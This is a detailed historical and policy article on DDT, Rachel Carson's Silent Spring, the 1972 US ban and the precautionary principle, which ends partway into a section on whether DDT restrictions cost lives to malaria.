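# DDT, Silent Spring and the precautionary principle, and their use in arguments about AI

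## What DDT did, what Rachel Carson argued and how the industry replied

DDT, short for dichlorodiphenyltrichloroethane, is a synthetic insecticide that remains lethal to insects for months. Allied armies used it against lice and malaria mosquitoes in the Second World War, and American farmers, foresters and householders began using it in 1945. In *Silent Spring* (1962), Rachel Carson accused the US government and the chemical industry of spreading DDT and similar poisons across the country while knowing little about their other effects. Ten years later the government cancelled nearly all domestic uses of DDT. Writers on regulation often name the episode as an origin of the precautionary principle, a family of rules holding that uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to postpone preventing it. Critics blame Carson and the restrictions for deaths from malaria. More recently, some people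 who warn about advanced artificial intelligence have compared their warnings to hers.

### A cheap poison that lasted

A German chemist first made DDT in 1874, but nobody found a use for it until 1939. That year Paul Müller, a chemist at the Swiss firm Geigy, discovered that it killed insects on contact. The discovery won him the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine in 1948.

DDT kills insects by disrupting their nerves. A nerve cell fires by opening small gates in its membrane to let in charged sodium atoms, then closes them almost at once. DDT lodges in the gates and holds them open, so the nerve keeps firing. The insect trembles, loses control of its legs and dies. DDT dissolves in fat and soaks through the waxy covering of an insect's body, so walking across a treated wall can kill an insect even if it eats nothing.

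Human skin absorbs dry DDT powder poorly, as Carson acknowledged, and mammals tolerate fairly large doses by mouth. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, put the dose that kills half the test animals at 60 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in dogs and 800 in rats. But a few parts per billion in the water killed half the test fish. Early confidence in DDT's safety was based on its short-term effects in people and other mammals.

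DDT was also cheap. Factories made it from two common industrial chemicals, chlorobenzene and chloral, when the war had cut supplies of pyrethrum, an insecticide from chrysanthemum flowers. Unlike pyrethrum, which breaks down quickly in sunlight, DDT breaks down slowly and hardly dissolves in water, so one coat on the inside walls of a house could kill mosquitoes for months. Spraying walls in this way, called indoor residual spraying, works against malaria because many of the mosquitoes that carry it rest on walls around the time they bite.

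DDT's first famous success was against typhus, which body lice carry. In the winter of 1943–44 the Allied authorities in Naples dusted more than a million people, blowing powder down collars and up sleeves, and the outbreak died away within weeks. Some of the early dusting used older louse powders. Spraying against malaria mosquitoes in Italy followed, and in the winter of 1945–46 another dusting campaign controlled lice among some two million people in Japan and Korea. Carson thought the public first came to believe DDT was harmless because soldiers, refugees and prisoners had worn it next to the skin without falling ill.

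Civilian sales of DDT started in 1945. By Carson's figures, American production of all synthetic pesticides rose from 124 million pounds in 1947 to 638 million in 1960. Surplus military aircraft made it easy to spray whole counties. In 1957 federal and state agriculture officials sprayed about 3.5 million acres to try to eradicate the gypsy moth, whose caterpillars strip oak trees, but the moths returned within a few years. On Long Island the planes dropped DDT in fuel oil over suburban gardens, dairy farms and commuters at railway stations. Contractors were paid by the gallon, so they sprayed some properties several times. One farmer north of New York City had asked officials not to spray her land, but they did, and two days later her cows' milk contained 14 parts per million of DDT. Federal rules allowed none in milk sold across state lines. A group of Long Island residents sued and lost,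 and the Supreme Court declined to hear their case.

### Persistence, biomagnification and resistance

Persistence is a chemical's tendency to remain in soil, water and living tissue for years without breaking down. It makes DDT useful on a bedroom wall, but in a field sprayed every year, each dose adds to what is left of the earlier ones. If, as an illustration, four-fifths of the residue survived each year, a yearly pound per acre would build towards five pounds, the level at which a year's loss equals a year's dose. The measurements Carson collected show this kind of accumulation, with as much as 15 pounds of DDT per acre in potato soils and 113 pounds under the trees in apple orchards. She pointed out that the old assurance that a pound per acre did no harm meant little if the farmer then applied another.

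Biomagnification is the rise in a chemical's concentration at each step up a food chain. An animal burns most of its food for energy and excretes much of the rest, but DDT stays in its body because it dissolves in fat and is hard to excrete. A fish that eats many times its own weight in plankton keeps much of the DDT the plankton contained, and a bird that lives on such fish accumulates DDT in the same way.

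Carson's main example was Clear Lake, a shallow lake north of San Francisco where swarms of non-biting gnats annoyed anglers and holidaymakers. In 1949 the local authorities treated the water with DDD, a close chemical relative of DDT that seemed less harmful to fish, at one part in 70 million. The gnats returned, and in 1954 the authorities repeated the treatment at one part in 50 million. That winter more than a hundred western grebes, diving birds that eat fish, died on the lake. More died after a third treatment in 1957. Investigators found no infectious disease in the bodies, and eventually someone tested the birds' fat.

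| Where the DDD was | Parts per million | Multiple of the level in the water |
|---|---|---|
| Lake water at the 1954 dose | 0.02 | 1 |
| Plankton | about 5 | 250 |
| Plant-eating fish | 40 to 300 | 2,000 to 15,000 |
| Brown bullhead, a carnivorous fish (highest reading) | 2,500 | 125,000 |
| Western grebes (fat) | 1,600 | 80,000 |

The multiples in the table come from Carson's own concentrations. She made an arithmetical slip in giving the concentration in plankton as 25 times that in water; it is 250 times. The table also overstates the build-up a little at the top of the food chain, because DDD collects in fat and a reading from fat is higher than one from a whole animal. But even if fat made up only a tenth of a grebe's weight and the rest of the bird held no DDD, the whole bird would still carry 160 parts per million, or 8,000 times the level in the water.

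Soon after the last treatment, chemists could find no DDD in the water. It had moved into the animals and plants. Plankton still contained 5.3 parts per million nearly two years later, after many short generations, and fish that hatched nine months after the spraying also contained DDD. The grebe colony fell from more than 1,000 nesting pairs to about 30 in 1960. Mercury in the lake may have contributed, so DDD may not explain every death, but the residues and the timing of the die-offs strongly suggest it played a part. California's health department, which said it saw no hazard to people, stopped the treatments in 1959. The birds recovered slowly, and Time's *Return of the Grebe* later credited scientists with saving the colony by changing the lake's ecology.

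Resistance is an insect population's inherited ability to survive an insecticide. Individual insects don't acquire it during their lives. In a large population, a few carry a gene that protects them. Resistant houseflies, for instance, make an enzyme that turns DDT into a less poisonous compound, DDE. Spraying kills most of the other insects, and the survivors produce the next generation. Suppose one insect in ten thousand is protected and spraying kills 95 per cent of the rest in each generation. The ratio of resistant to ordinary insects then grows twentyfold per generation, and after four generations about 94 per cent of the population is resistant. Resistance spreads more slowly in practice, because resistant insects breed with ordinary ones and sprayers miss places. Carson wrote that it usually took two or three years to develop.

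Persistence makes this worse, since a residue that lasts for months keeps selecting for resistant insects all that time. About a dozen species had become resistant to older insecticides before 1945. According to the National Academies, DDT was the first pesticide to which resistance developed quickly and on a wide scale. By 1960, 137 species were resistant to insecticides of some kind. The number of resistant malaria mosquito species rose from 5 in 1956 to 28 in early 1960. In Greece, where spraying began in 1946, mosquitoes were resting unharmed on treated walls within a few years. Lice, which DDT had controlled in Naples, also became resistant. In the winter of 1950–51, Korean soldiers had more lice after a dusting than before it.

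### What Carson argued

Carson had spent most of her working life as a biologist and editor at the US Fish and Wildlife Service, where these problems were already known. By 1947 the Service was running field studies of pesticides in the West. Its biologists warned that laboratory toxicity was a poor guide, because a spraying that killed few fish or birds directly might still starve them by killing the insects they ate. Carson gathered scattered work like this and presented it to general readers. She opened Silent Spring with a fable about an American town where the birds, bees and fish have gone and children die suddenly. At the end of the chapter she told readers that the town did not exist and that she knew of no place that had suffered all of these misfortunes, though each had happened somewhere.

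Carson's evidence that spraying killed birds was strong. At Michigan State University, George Wallace and his student John Mehner were already counting robins when the university began spraying its elms against Dutch elm disease in 1954. The campus had an estimated 370 adult robins before the spraying. A few years later it had two or three dozen each spring, and in June 1957 Mehner could find only one young bird. Roy Barker, of the Illinois Natural History Survey, worked out that DDT stuck to the elm leaves, earthworms ate the fallen leaves, and robins ate the worms. Eleven large worms could carry a fatal dose, and a robin can eat that many in about ten minutes. The robins' bodies contained chemical residues, and a comparison of sprayed and unsprayed areas in Wisconsin put robin deaths at 86 per cent or more. Carson's evidence on breeding was less complete. Wallace had records of eggs that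 never hatched and high DDT readings in ovaries and testes, but nobody had yet discovered the eggshell thinning that later explained the decline of several birds of prey.

Carson's claim that insects were becoming resistant to insecticides was equally well supported, and her best evidence came from people who wanted insecticides to work. The World Health Organization, which had commissioned a survey of the problem from the entomologist A. W. A. Brown, called resistance the most important single problem facing its programmes against disease-carrying insects. Carson objected that heavy agricultural and public spraying was making insects resistant to chemicals that doctors needed.

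Carson's chapter on cancer rests on much weaker evidence. For DDT itself, she cited liver tumours in laboratory animals, which the government scientists who found them were unsure how to classify, and Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who rated DDT a carcinogen. She added case histories from Malcolm Hargraves, a blood specialist at the Mayo Clinic. One described a woman who hated spiders, sprayed her cellar repeatedly with DDT in petroleum distillate, and died of leukaemia within months. Hargraves said that nearly all his patients with such diseases had been exposed to pesticides or solvents. But a great many healthy Americans had been exposed too, and without a comparison group his case histories could not show whether exposure had caused the diseases. The solvents could also have been responsible rather than the DDT, since doctors already knew that benzene, a common ingredient,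 caused leukaemia. Carson also cited the rise in cancer's share of deaths, from 4 per cent in 1900 to 15 per cent in 1958, without allowing for the fall in deaths from infection, which left more people alive to develop cancer.

Carson acknowledged that most cancers take many years to appear and that civilians had lived with DDT only since about 1945, so any full effect still lay ahead. This delay is a good reason to start investigating, but it doesn't show whether DDT causes cancer.

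Carson's account of DDT in the human body has a similar gap. Studies had found an average of 5.3 to 7.4 parts per million in the fat of people with no special exposure, and she called these amounts potentially harmful based on animal experiments. Two government scientists disagreed about whether storage ever levelled off. Arnold Lehman of the Food and Drug Administration saw no ceiling, while Wayland Hayes of the Public Health Service held that each person reached an equilibrium and excreted the excess. Carson wrote that for practical purposes it hardly mattered who was right, but it mattered a good deal, because if Hayes was right, a lifetime of small doses would not add up without limit. Hayes had also fed DDT to prison volunteers for months without seeing them fall ill.

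Carson's argument about consent did not depend on settling these questions. She wrote that officials and companies had exposed enormous numbers of people to poisons "without their consent and often without their knowledge", with little or no prior study of the effects on soil, water, wildlife or people. The Long Island residents were her example. She argued that the people who bore the risk should decide whether to accept it, and that they needed the facts to do so. She ranked chemical contamination beside nuclear war as the central problem of the age.

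Carson's proposals were more moderate than her language. "It is not my contention that chemical insecticides must never be used," she wrote, and she said that no responsible person would ignore insect-borne disease. She quoted with approval the Dutch plant-protection official C. J. Briejèr, who advised spraying as little as possible. Her model was A. D. Pickett's work in the apple orchards of Nova Scotia. Growers there relied on the pests' natural enemies, timed their spraying to avoid killing those enemies, and sometimes used very weak doses of DDT itself. They harvested as much good fruit as their neighbours and spent 10 to 20 per cent of what most other apple-growing areas spent on insecticide. She also wrote at length about releasing sterilised male insects, a method that had wiped out the screw-worm, a livestock parasite, in the south-eastern United States.

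### How the industry replied

*The New Yorker* began printing extracts from *Silent Spring* in June 1962, and the book came out on 27 September. By then the chemical companies had been responding to safety concerns for more than a decade, as the historian Elena Conis describes in *Denial, Distraction, Doubt, and Deceit on the Road to Scientific Disinformation*, an essay for the history site Process. When a congressional committee started asking about chemicals in food in 1950, the Manufacturing Chemists' Association, whose members included Dow, DuPont and Monsanto, hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The firm courted journalists and bought radio time for executives to discuss their products' safety. In Carson's case, the association decided to try to influence people who shaped opinion and to support scientists who were already criticising her, rather than fight her arguments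 in public. Conis adds that it paid to spread damaging claims about her without much regard for whether they were true. Encyclopedia.com's article *Silent Spring* puts the cost of the industry's campaign at a quarter of a million dollars.

Individual companies objected more loudly. Velsicol, the only maker of the insecticides chlordane and heptachlor, threatened legal action against Carson's publisher, Houghton Mifflin, and the magazines *The New Yorker* and *Audubon*. Their lawyers had already checked the text, and all three went ahead with publication. Monsanto printed 5,000 copies of "The Desolate Year", a parody of Carson's fable in which a country without pesticides falls to famine and disease. The parody was effective, but Carson had not proposed eliminating pesticides.

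The best-known opponent was Robert White-Stevens, a biochemist at American Cyanamid, who argued against Carson in a CBS documentary in April 1963. If people followed her teachings, he said, "we would return to the Dark Ages", and insects and disease would inherit the earth. Elsewhere he called her a fanatic for the balance of nature. Other critics attacked her personally. She had a master's degree in zoology but no doctorate or university post, and they portrayed her as an amateur and a hysterical woman. Ezra Taft Benson, a former Secretary of Agriculture, reportedly asked in a letter to Dwight Eisenhower why a childless "spinster" should care so much about genetics, and concluded that she was probably a communist.

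The book also drew respectable criticism. Ira Baldwin, a bacteriologist at the University of Wisconsin, reviewed it for the journal *Science*. He praised Carson's research but compared the result to a prosecutor's plea that made no attempt to weigh gains against losses. The comparison was fair. Carson herself said that the world had heard much about victories over disease and little about the defeats. She wrote about the defeats and never estimated how many lives DDT had saved. One of her own examples shows how much good spraying could do, even if only for a year. In an Egyptian village, fly control in 1950 cut infant deaths by nearly half. Carson's point was that the flies became resistant the next year and the deaths went back up.

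Carson's critics said that farmers could not feed the country without pesticides. She answered that American farms already produced too much, and that taxpayers were spending over a billion dollars a year to store the surplus. This was a reasonable reply to the claim that the United States needed ever more spraying, but it did not show how much food farmers would lose by spraying less, and it had little relevance to countries without a surplus. The Nova Scotia orchards were better evidence, but only for one crop in one region.

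### The advisory report of May 1963

President Kennedy asked his Science Advisory Committee to look into the dispute, and he released its report, *Use of Pesticides*, on 15 May 1963. In a statement at the front, he said he had already told the responsible agencies to carry out the recommendations and to draft legislation for Congress. The panel had nine members, including James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. The Harvard Crimson reported that the panel fully acknowledged the benefits of modern pesticides, found that current use was putting public health in needless danger, and sharply criticised federal controls. The panel noted that the Food and Drug Administration checked for residues only in food that crossed state lines, a gap Carson had also described.

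The report by the President's Science Advisory Committee largely vindicated Carson on wildlife, residues and lax regulation, and it named the elimination of persistent toxic pesticides as a goal. It was not the complete vindication that her admirers have called it. The panel put a chapter on the gains from pesticides before its discussion of the hazards, a weighing that Baldwin had found missing from Carson's book, and held that farmers and health services had to go on using pesticides. It set no date for ending the use of DDT. It also treated slow harm to human health as a matter for research, whereas Carson had written as though much of the answer was already known.

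The panel also asked Congress to close a loophole in registration, the government's licence to sell a pesticide for a given use. A company that failed to get a licence could register its product "under protest" and keep selling it while the government tried to prove its case. Carson, gravely ill with breast cancer, testified before Congress in 1963 and died on 14 April 1964. The amendment that ended protest registration became law four weeks later.

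## Was the 1972 US ban a precautionary decision?

On 14 June 1972 William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), cancelled nearly all the remaining uses of DDT in the United States. Whether he was acting on the precautionary principle depends on which version of the principle one means. Governments adopted a weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration. They agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it, but they left open when to act. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote a strong version in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Under their version, which does not mention cost, people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause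 and effect, and those who want to carry on the activity should bear the burden of proof.

There is a good case that precautionary regulation began with the 1972 ban. Nobody had shown that DDT caused cancer in people, and after seven months of testimony the hearing examiner recommended keeping it on sale. Ruckelshaus banned it anyway, partly because of tumours in mice, under a law that required manufacturers to prove their products safe. An appeals court upheld his decision while accepting that the evidence might have supported the opposite one.

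There is also a good case that the ban was ordinary risk-benefit balancing and didn't depend on the idea of precaution. By 1972, Americans had used DDT for 27 years, *Silent Spring* had been out for ten, and four official committees had recommended phasing DDT out. Ruckelshaus had strong evidence of harm to birds and fish, compared it with the benefits of each use, and kept the uses that seemed worth the harm.

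### Thin eggshells

In 1967 the British ecologist Derek Ratcliffe proposed an explanation in *Nature* for the decline of several birds of prey. He had found broken eggs in the nests of peregrine falcons and wondered whether the shells had changed. Egg collecting had once been a popular hobby in Britain, so he could weigh emptied, dated shells going back decades. He divided each shell's weight by its length times its breadth to get a rough measure of thickness for eggs of different sizes. In peregrine shells this measure had fallen by about a fifth, starting abruptly in the late 1940s.

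Joseph Hickey and Daniel Anderson, of the University of Wisconsin, published similar work on American birds in *Science* in 1968. They examined more than 1,700 eggs from museums and private collections. Shell thickness in three declining species of birds of prey had fallen by 19 per cent or more, starting in 1947. They also collected herring gull eggs from five states and found that the shells were thinner where the eggs contained more residue from DDT and related chemicals.

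The shell thinning coincided with the use of DDT, but much else changed after the war, so old eggs alone were not enough to show that DDT was the cause. Feeding experiments provided more evidence. In 1969 Robert Heath and colleagues at a federal wildlife laboratory reported that captive mallards fed DDE, the compound that DDT turns into in the body, laid eggs with thinner shells that cracked more often. They also produced fewer surviving ducklings.

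### The lawsuits and the burden of proof

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), founded in 1967 by scientists and a lawyer after they sued a Long Island mosquito commission over DDT, took this evidence to the federal government. In October 1969 it asked the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then licensed pesticides, to begin cancelling every registration of DDT and to suspend sales in the meantime. He began cancelling four uses, which *Toward a Noisier Spring* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1974) described as insignificant. EDF then went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

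The most important ruling was *Environmental Defense Fund v. Ruckelshaus*, decided on 7 January 1971. Writing for a 2–1 majority, Judge David Bazelon held that the government had to start cancellation whenever there was a "substantial question" about a pesticide's safety. The Secretary had admitted there was such a question by saying that DDT needed more study, so he could not go on studying it in private. Once cancellation began, the manufacturer had to prove the product safe. Bazelon took this rule from the debates over the 1964 amendment that had ended registration under protest, in which Congresswoman Leonor Sullivan had argued that great damage could occur while the government was still collecting data.

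This comes close to the Wingspread rule, but under Bazelon's ruling doubt about safety was enough only to force a public hearing. After the hearing, officials could still weigh benefits against risks and keep a pesticide despite "a substantial degree of risk". He added that they should give more weight to controlling disease than to protecting a commercial crop. The third judge, Roger Robb, dissented, complaining that the court was trying to manage the Department of Agriculture.

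EPA had taken over pesticide regulation in December 1970. Within days of the ruling, it issued cancellation notices for all remaining uses of DDT, although it twice refused to suspend sales while the case went on. Thirty-one companies that made DDT products asked for a hearing.

### What was left to ban

American use of DDT had been falling for years before the 1972 ban. EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972) reports a fall from nearly 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 13 million in 1971. Use fell because insects had become resistant, chemists had developed better insecticides, and users had grown worried about side effects. Federal restrictions also contributed, though most came late. According to EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975), the Department of Agriculture began cutting its own spraying in 1958, from 4.9 million acres in 1957 to about 100,000 in 1967. It cancelled registrations for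 various crops and household pests between 1967 and 1970. Eight states had outlawed DDT except in emergencies.

The 1972 order ended what remained of a shrinking market for DDT. Over 80 per cent of the DDT still in use was applied to cotton. The decline makes the ban look less bold and helps to explain why Ruckelshaus found so little benefit in continued use. But DDT lasts for decades, and 13 million pounds a year was still a lot to add to rivers and soils that already contained it.

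### One hearing, two conclusions

The hearing ran from August 1971 to March 1972, and EPA counted 125 expert witnesses and 9,312 pages of transcript. Edmund Sweeney, the examiner, issued his findings on 25 April. The lawn-care trade press was delighted with them. *The DDT Finale*, a 1972 editorial, quoted Sweeney's advice that critics compare their "skimpy evidence of risk" with the proven benefits. Ruckelshaus decided to review the case himself, heard oral argument in May and reversed most of Sweeney's recommendations.

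| Question | Sweeney | Ruckelshaus |
|---|---|---|
| Does DDT cause cancer in people? | It is not a cancer hazard | It is a potential carcinogen |
| Does it harm fish and birds? | It can, but the uses under review do not | Yes, and it spreads far from where people spray it |
| Should farmers keep using it on cotton? | Yes, until better substitutes arrive | No, substitutes already exist |
| Should health officials keep it? | Yes | Yes, under a restrictive label |

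Ruckelshaus discussed the findings of his judge, Sweeney, at length and explained where he disagreed, though defenders of DDT often say he ignored them. Jim Easter, a blogger who obtained Sweeney's 173 typewritten pages through university librarians, disproved their claim in a 2007 post that another blog has preserved as *Ruckelshaus, Sweeney and DDT* (2020). Easter also noticed that people who quote Sweeney tend to leave out his findings that DDT builds up through food chains and can harm fish when it enters water directly. Sweeney also thought that cotton growers should use less of it.

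EPA's *DDT* (1975), a review that Congress ordered, reprints Ruckelshaus's opinion. The notice at the top of the opinion gives the date of issue as 14 June 1972. EPA's online archive lists the opinion under 30 June, the day Ruckelshaus signed the notice for publication.

Ruckelshaus read the pesticide law as requiring him to compare risks with benefits. On wildlife he used the ordinary civil standard, the preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. The manufacturers objected that the feeding experiments gave exaggerated doses to birds under stress, and that the statistical evidence linking DDE to broken eggs in the wild was weak. He answered that the laboratory results and field observations agreed, and that he had a hypothesis that might explain them. He was not convinced by the main witness against the eggshell studies, a graduate student with limited training in statistics.

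Ruckelshaus reasoned differently about cancer. DDT had produced liver tumours in mice, and most of the cancer researchers who testified thought this made it a potential human carcinogen. The Surgeon General testified that he had no information that would justify calling it one. The manufacturers pointed to studies of volunteers and factory workers who had stayed healthy. Ruckelshaus replied that those studies were too short to detect a disease that takes many years to appear, and that everyone carried some DDT, so researchers could hardly find an unexposed group for comparison. He called the possibility of cancer "remote and unquantifiable". He thought it meant that anyone who wanted to keep using DDT should be able to show a public benefit, though it was no reason to panic.

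For most crops, EPA administrator William Ruckelshaus saw little benefit from DDT that other insecticides would not provide. Cotton was still profitable in Arkansas and Texas, where farmers had cut back on DDT. The main substitute, methyl parathion, was much more dangerous to the people who handled it, but it broke down quickly and did not accumulate in food chains. Ruckelshaus delayed the ban until 31 December 1972 so that officials could train farmers to use methyl parathion.

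Ruckelshaus also divided the burden of proof more carefully than Bazelon had. EPA first had to present evidence of risk, so manufacturers did not have to disprove every imaginable harm. If EPA relied on substitutes, it also had to present evidence that they existed. Manufacturers and users then had to persuade Ruckelshaus that the benefits were worth the risk. The D.C. Circuit used much the same arrangement for two other insecticides, heptachlor and chlordane, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1976).

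The ban was therefore based mostly on weighing risks against benefits, though Ruckelshaus took a precautionary approach to cancer. His cancer argument satisfies the Rio version of the principle, since he refused to wait for certainty about a serious harm and considered the cost of acting. It does not satisfy the Wingspread version, because he would have let a large enough benefit outweigh the risk. He would probably have banned DDT on cotton even without the evidence of tumours in mice, because he thought the damage to wildlife was better established than the danger to people, and substitutes were available for nearly every crop.

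### Exceptions and appeals

The order did not apply to exports. In the United States, health officials could still use DDT against disease, the government and the armed forces could use it for quarantine, and doctors could prescribe it for body lice. Ruckelshaus gave growers of onions, sweet potatoes and sweet peppers a chance to show that they needed it, but EPA ended these last farm uses in April 1973 (Environmental Law Reporter, *Cancellation of Last Agricultural Registrations for DDT Use*, 1973). The agency later temporarily allowed DDT against a weevil that attacks peas and an outbreak of tussock moths in north-western forests. In 1975 it refused Louisiana's request to spray 2.25 million pounds on cotton.

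The manufacturers appealed to have the order struck down, and EDF appealed to have the health and quarantine exceptions removed. Both lost on 13 December 1973. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), Malcolm Wilkey wrote for the court that the record contained "substantial evidence" for the ban, which in American law means enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion. The ban could stand even though the same record might have supported keeping DDT and nobody had proved the hazard beyond reasonable doubt. Wilkey saw no need to defer to Sweeney, a specialist in coal-mine accidents. He also said the judges were not deciding whether they would have banned DDT themselves, so the ruling is weak support for the claim that a court endorsed the science.

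The ban's costs turned out to be small. EPA estimated in 1975 that it had added $7.75 million a year to the cost of growing cotton, or 2.2 cents per American. Witnesses at the hearing had predicted up to about $54 million. About 10,000 farms in the south-east bore most of the actual cost, at more than $600 each, a serious sum for a small grower in a bad year.

### Where the precautionary principle came from

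The principle that governments adopted at Rio in 1992 comes mainly from West German law. In the early 1970s West German officials developed the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly the principle of taking care in advance, for their air pollution policy. A federal statute of 1974 required operators of industrial plants to take precautions against pollution as well as to avoid known dangers. In the 1980s the government used the principle to justify deep cuts in sulphur emissions, which many scientists suspected of killing forests. German negotiators brought it to talks on the North Sea, where ministers accepted it in 1987. West Germany banned DDT in 1972, but smoke and acid rain influenced the principle's development more than DDT did.

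DDT more plausibly influenced American pesticide law. Bazelon relied on the 1964 amendment, which Carson's book had helped to bring about. But the idea of making companies prove safety was older. Congress had applied it in 1954 to anyone seeking permission to leave pesticide residues on food. In 1958 Congress went further with the Delaney clause, which banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, however useful the additive was. That clause is much closer to strong precaution than anything in the DDT order.

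Congress, with the DDT case fresh in mind, also chose to weigh costs and benefits rather than adopt a precautionary statute. When it rewrote the pesticide law in October 1972, it told EPA to prevent "unreasonable" harm. The D.C. Circuit quoted the definition in a footnote to its 1973 decision. Under that definition, officials must consider the economic, social and environmental costs and benefits of a pesticide.

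### Can anyone follow the strong version?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance. Nearly every choice carries some risk, including the choice to regulate, so a rule against risky choices forbids both acting and doing nothing. In his view, the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. In the case of the 1972 ban, it would have forbidden both the use of DDT, which might cause cancer, and a switch to methyl parathion, which could poison farm workers.

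The philosopher Daniel Steel replied in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a sensible version of the principle includes a test of consistency. Decision-makers first set how serious a harm must be, and how good the evidence for it, to call for precautions. They then apply the same thresholds to the remedy, and reject it if its own harms meet them. If the threshold is lasting damage across a whole continent, the principle favours switching from DDT to methyl parathion, because DDT meets that threshold while methyl parathion's harm is local and training can reduce it.

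Steel's reply frees the principle from contradiction, but somebody has to choose the thresholds, and a threshold of death by poisoning would have counted against methyl parathion. Choosing sensibly means comparing one harm with another, which is much of what Ruckelshaus was already doing. The choice is harder where DDT protects people from malaria, because going without it can lead to deaths. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

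### How much did the book matter?

Ruckelshaus credited *Silent Spring* with stirring public concern about pesticides. The historian Douglas Brinkley goes much further in *Silent Spring Revolution*, writing that Carson, "full stop", sparked an ecological revolution. Other historians think this gives one author too much credit. The New Republic's review of Brinkley's book, *The Problem With Silent Spring Environmentalism*, contrasts it with Chad Montrie's *The Myth of Silent Spring*, which argues that several important grassroots movements developed largely without her influence. The reviewer also names campaigns that Brinkley passes over, such as those against strip mining and black lung, a disease of coal miners.

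The history of DDT partly supports the sceptics. DDT use peaked three years before Silent Spring was published. The Long Island residents, led by Marjorie Spock, had sued over spraying in the 1950s, and Spock's motive was to protect her partner, who was in poor health. The eggshell studies, which supplied some of the best evidence in 1972, came out after Carson's death, and EDF's lawyers had to force a hearing. But Montrie's argument is about environmentalism in general and is weaker for pesticides, where Silent Spring led directly to a presidential report and, through it, to the law under which EDF won. Without Carson, American farmers would probably have gone on abandoning DDT as insects became resistant, but a national ban by 1972 seems much less likely.

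### What later evidence has shown

The wildlife findings have held up well. By 1975 EPA had reviewed nearly 500 newer articles and found none that overturned them. The agency was checking its own decision, but later research by others has supported its conclusion. Biologists had also found a mechanism for the shell thinning, in which DDE interferes with an enzyme that moves calcium into the shell. Shells were already growing thicker as residues fell, and ospreys off Long Island had gone from raising 4 young a year to 26.

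The lower 48 states had fewer than 500 nesting pairs of bald eagles in the early 1960s and, by the US Fish and Wildlife Service's estimate, more than 71,000 in 2018–19. The ban was not the only cause, since the government also protected nesting sites and prosecuted people who shot eagles, and captive breeding helped peregrines. The thickening shells are better evidence of the ban's effect than the number of birds, because laws against shooting do not affect shell thickness. DDT contamination has persisted since the ban. In 2013 Joseph Burnett and colleagues reported thin shells and poor hatching among California condors that fed on dead sea lions, which still carried DDE from waste that a DDT factory had released decades before.

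The evidence that DDT causes cancer is stronger than it was in 1972, but still incomplete. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified DDT as "probably carcinogenic to humans". It judged the evidence sufficient in animals but limited in humans, where studies linked DDT to non-Hodgkin lymphoma and cancers of the liver and testicles. The classification is based on the strength of the evidence, so a chemical that poses only a small risk can still receive it.

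Most studies that measured DDE in adult women found no connection with breast cancer. Barbara Cohn and colleagues suspected that age at exposure mattered, and they tested blood samples taken in Oakland, California, between 1959 and 1967 from women who were pregnant or had just given birth. In 2007 they reported that, among women who had been under 14 when DDT came into wide use, those with the most DDT in their blood were about five times as likely to develop breast cancer before 50 as those with the least. In 2015 they found nearly four times the risk among daughters whose mothers had high levels during pregnancy. Each study included little more than a hundred women with cancer, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, the studies of healthy adult volunteers that the manufacturers cited in 1972 could not have detected it.

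## Did restrictions on DDT cost lives to malaria?

Many writers blame the campaign against DDT for deaths from malaria, although the 1972 ban exempted exports and public health uses. Some malaria specialists argue that rich countries used DDT to end their own malaria, then discouraged poor countries from spraying it inside houses, and that people died as a result. Their argument is partly right, but nobody has worked out how many people died. The cruder claim that Rachel Carson killed millions, popular with some political commentators, gets the history wrong.

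### The case for DDT on bedroom walls

In December 2000, malaria was killing about a million African children a year. Governments were about to meet in Johannesburg to finish a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, and some 260 environmental groups wanted it to eliminate DDT. Amir Attaran, who worked on international health at Harvard, and Rajendra Maharaj, who helped to run malaria control in South Africa, called this view "stunningly naive" in *Doctoring malaria, badly* (2000). They pointed out that indoor residual spraying uses only 2 grams of DDT per square metre and releases little of it outdoors. A house with 200 square metres of wall therefore needs 400 grams, less than the pound that American planes had often dropped on a single acre of woodland.

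A country could stop using DDT on farms, and avoid most of the pollution, while still spraying houses. The United States used about 5,900 tonnes in 1971, mostly on cotton. In 2001 the whole world used 5,388 tonnes against malaria and leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease that sandflies carry, according to *Global trends in the production and use of DDT* (van den Berg, Manuweera and Konradsen, 2017).

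DDT was also unusually practical. It lasts so long on walls that two rounds of spraying a year are enough. *Global Fight against Malaria*, a history of malaria control, reports that it cost less than the shorter-lived insecticides of the 1950s. India's malaria cases fell from an estimated 100 million a year in the early twentieth century to about 100,000 in 1965, according to figures collected in *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012).

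*Balancing risks on the backs of the poor* (Attaran, 2000), which the American entomologist Donald Roberts co-wrote, argued that these benefits easily justified the risks. Roberts had already published some of the most direct statistical evidence. In 1997 he and his colleagues compared malaria rates with house-spraying rates in 21 countries of the Americas, after adjusting for how many blood samples each country tested. Malaria rose as spraying fell. Ecuador, which had increased its use of DDT after 1993, was the only country to report a large drop in malaria, of 61 per cent. The comparison is good evidence that spraying worked, but weaker evidence of how much harm came from losing DDT in particular, because a government that stops spraying houses has often cut its clinics and drug supplies too.

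The claim about donors is harder to check. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *When Politics Kills* names Belize, Mozambique and Bolivia as countries that dropped DDT for fear of losing aid. The institute is a free-market think tank that campaigns against regulation, but others have made the same complaint. The journalist Tina Rosenberg argued in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2004 that the American ban did not legally prevent Mozambique from using DDT, but that countries that depended on American and European aid had little choice in practice.

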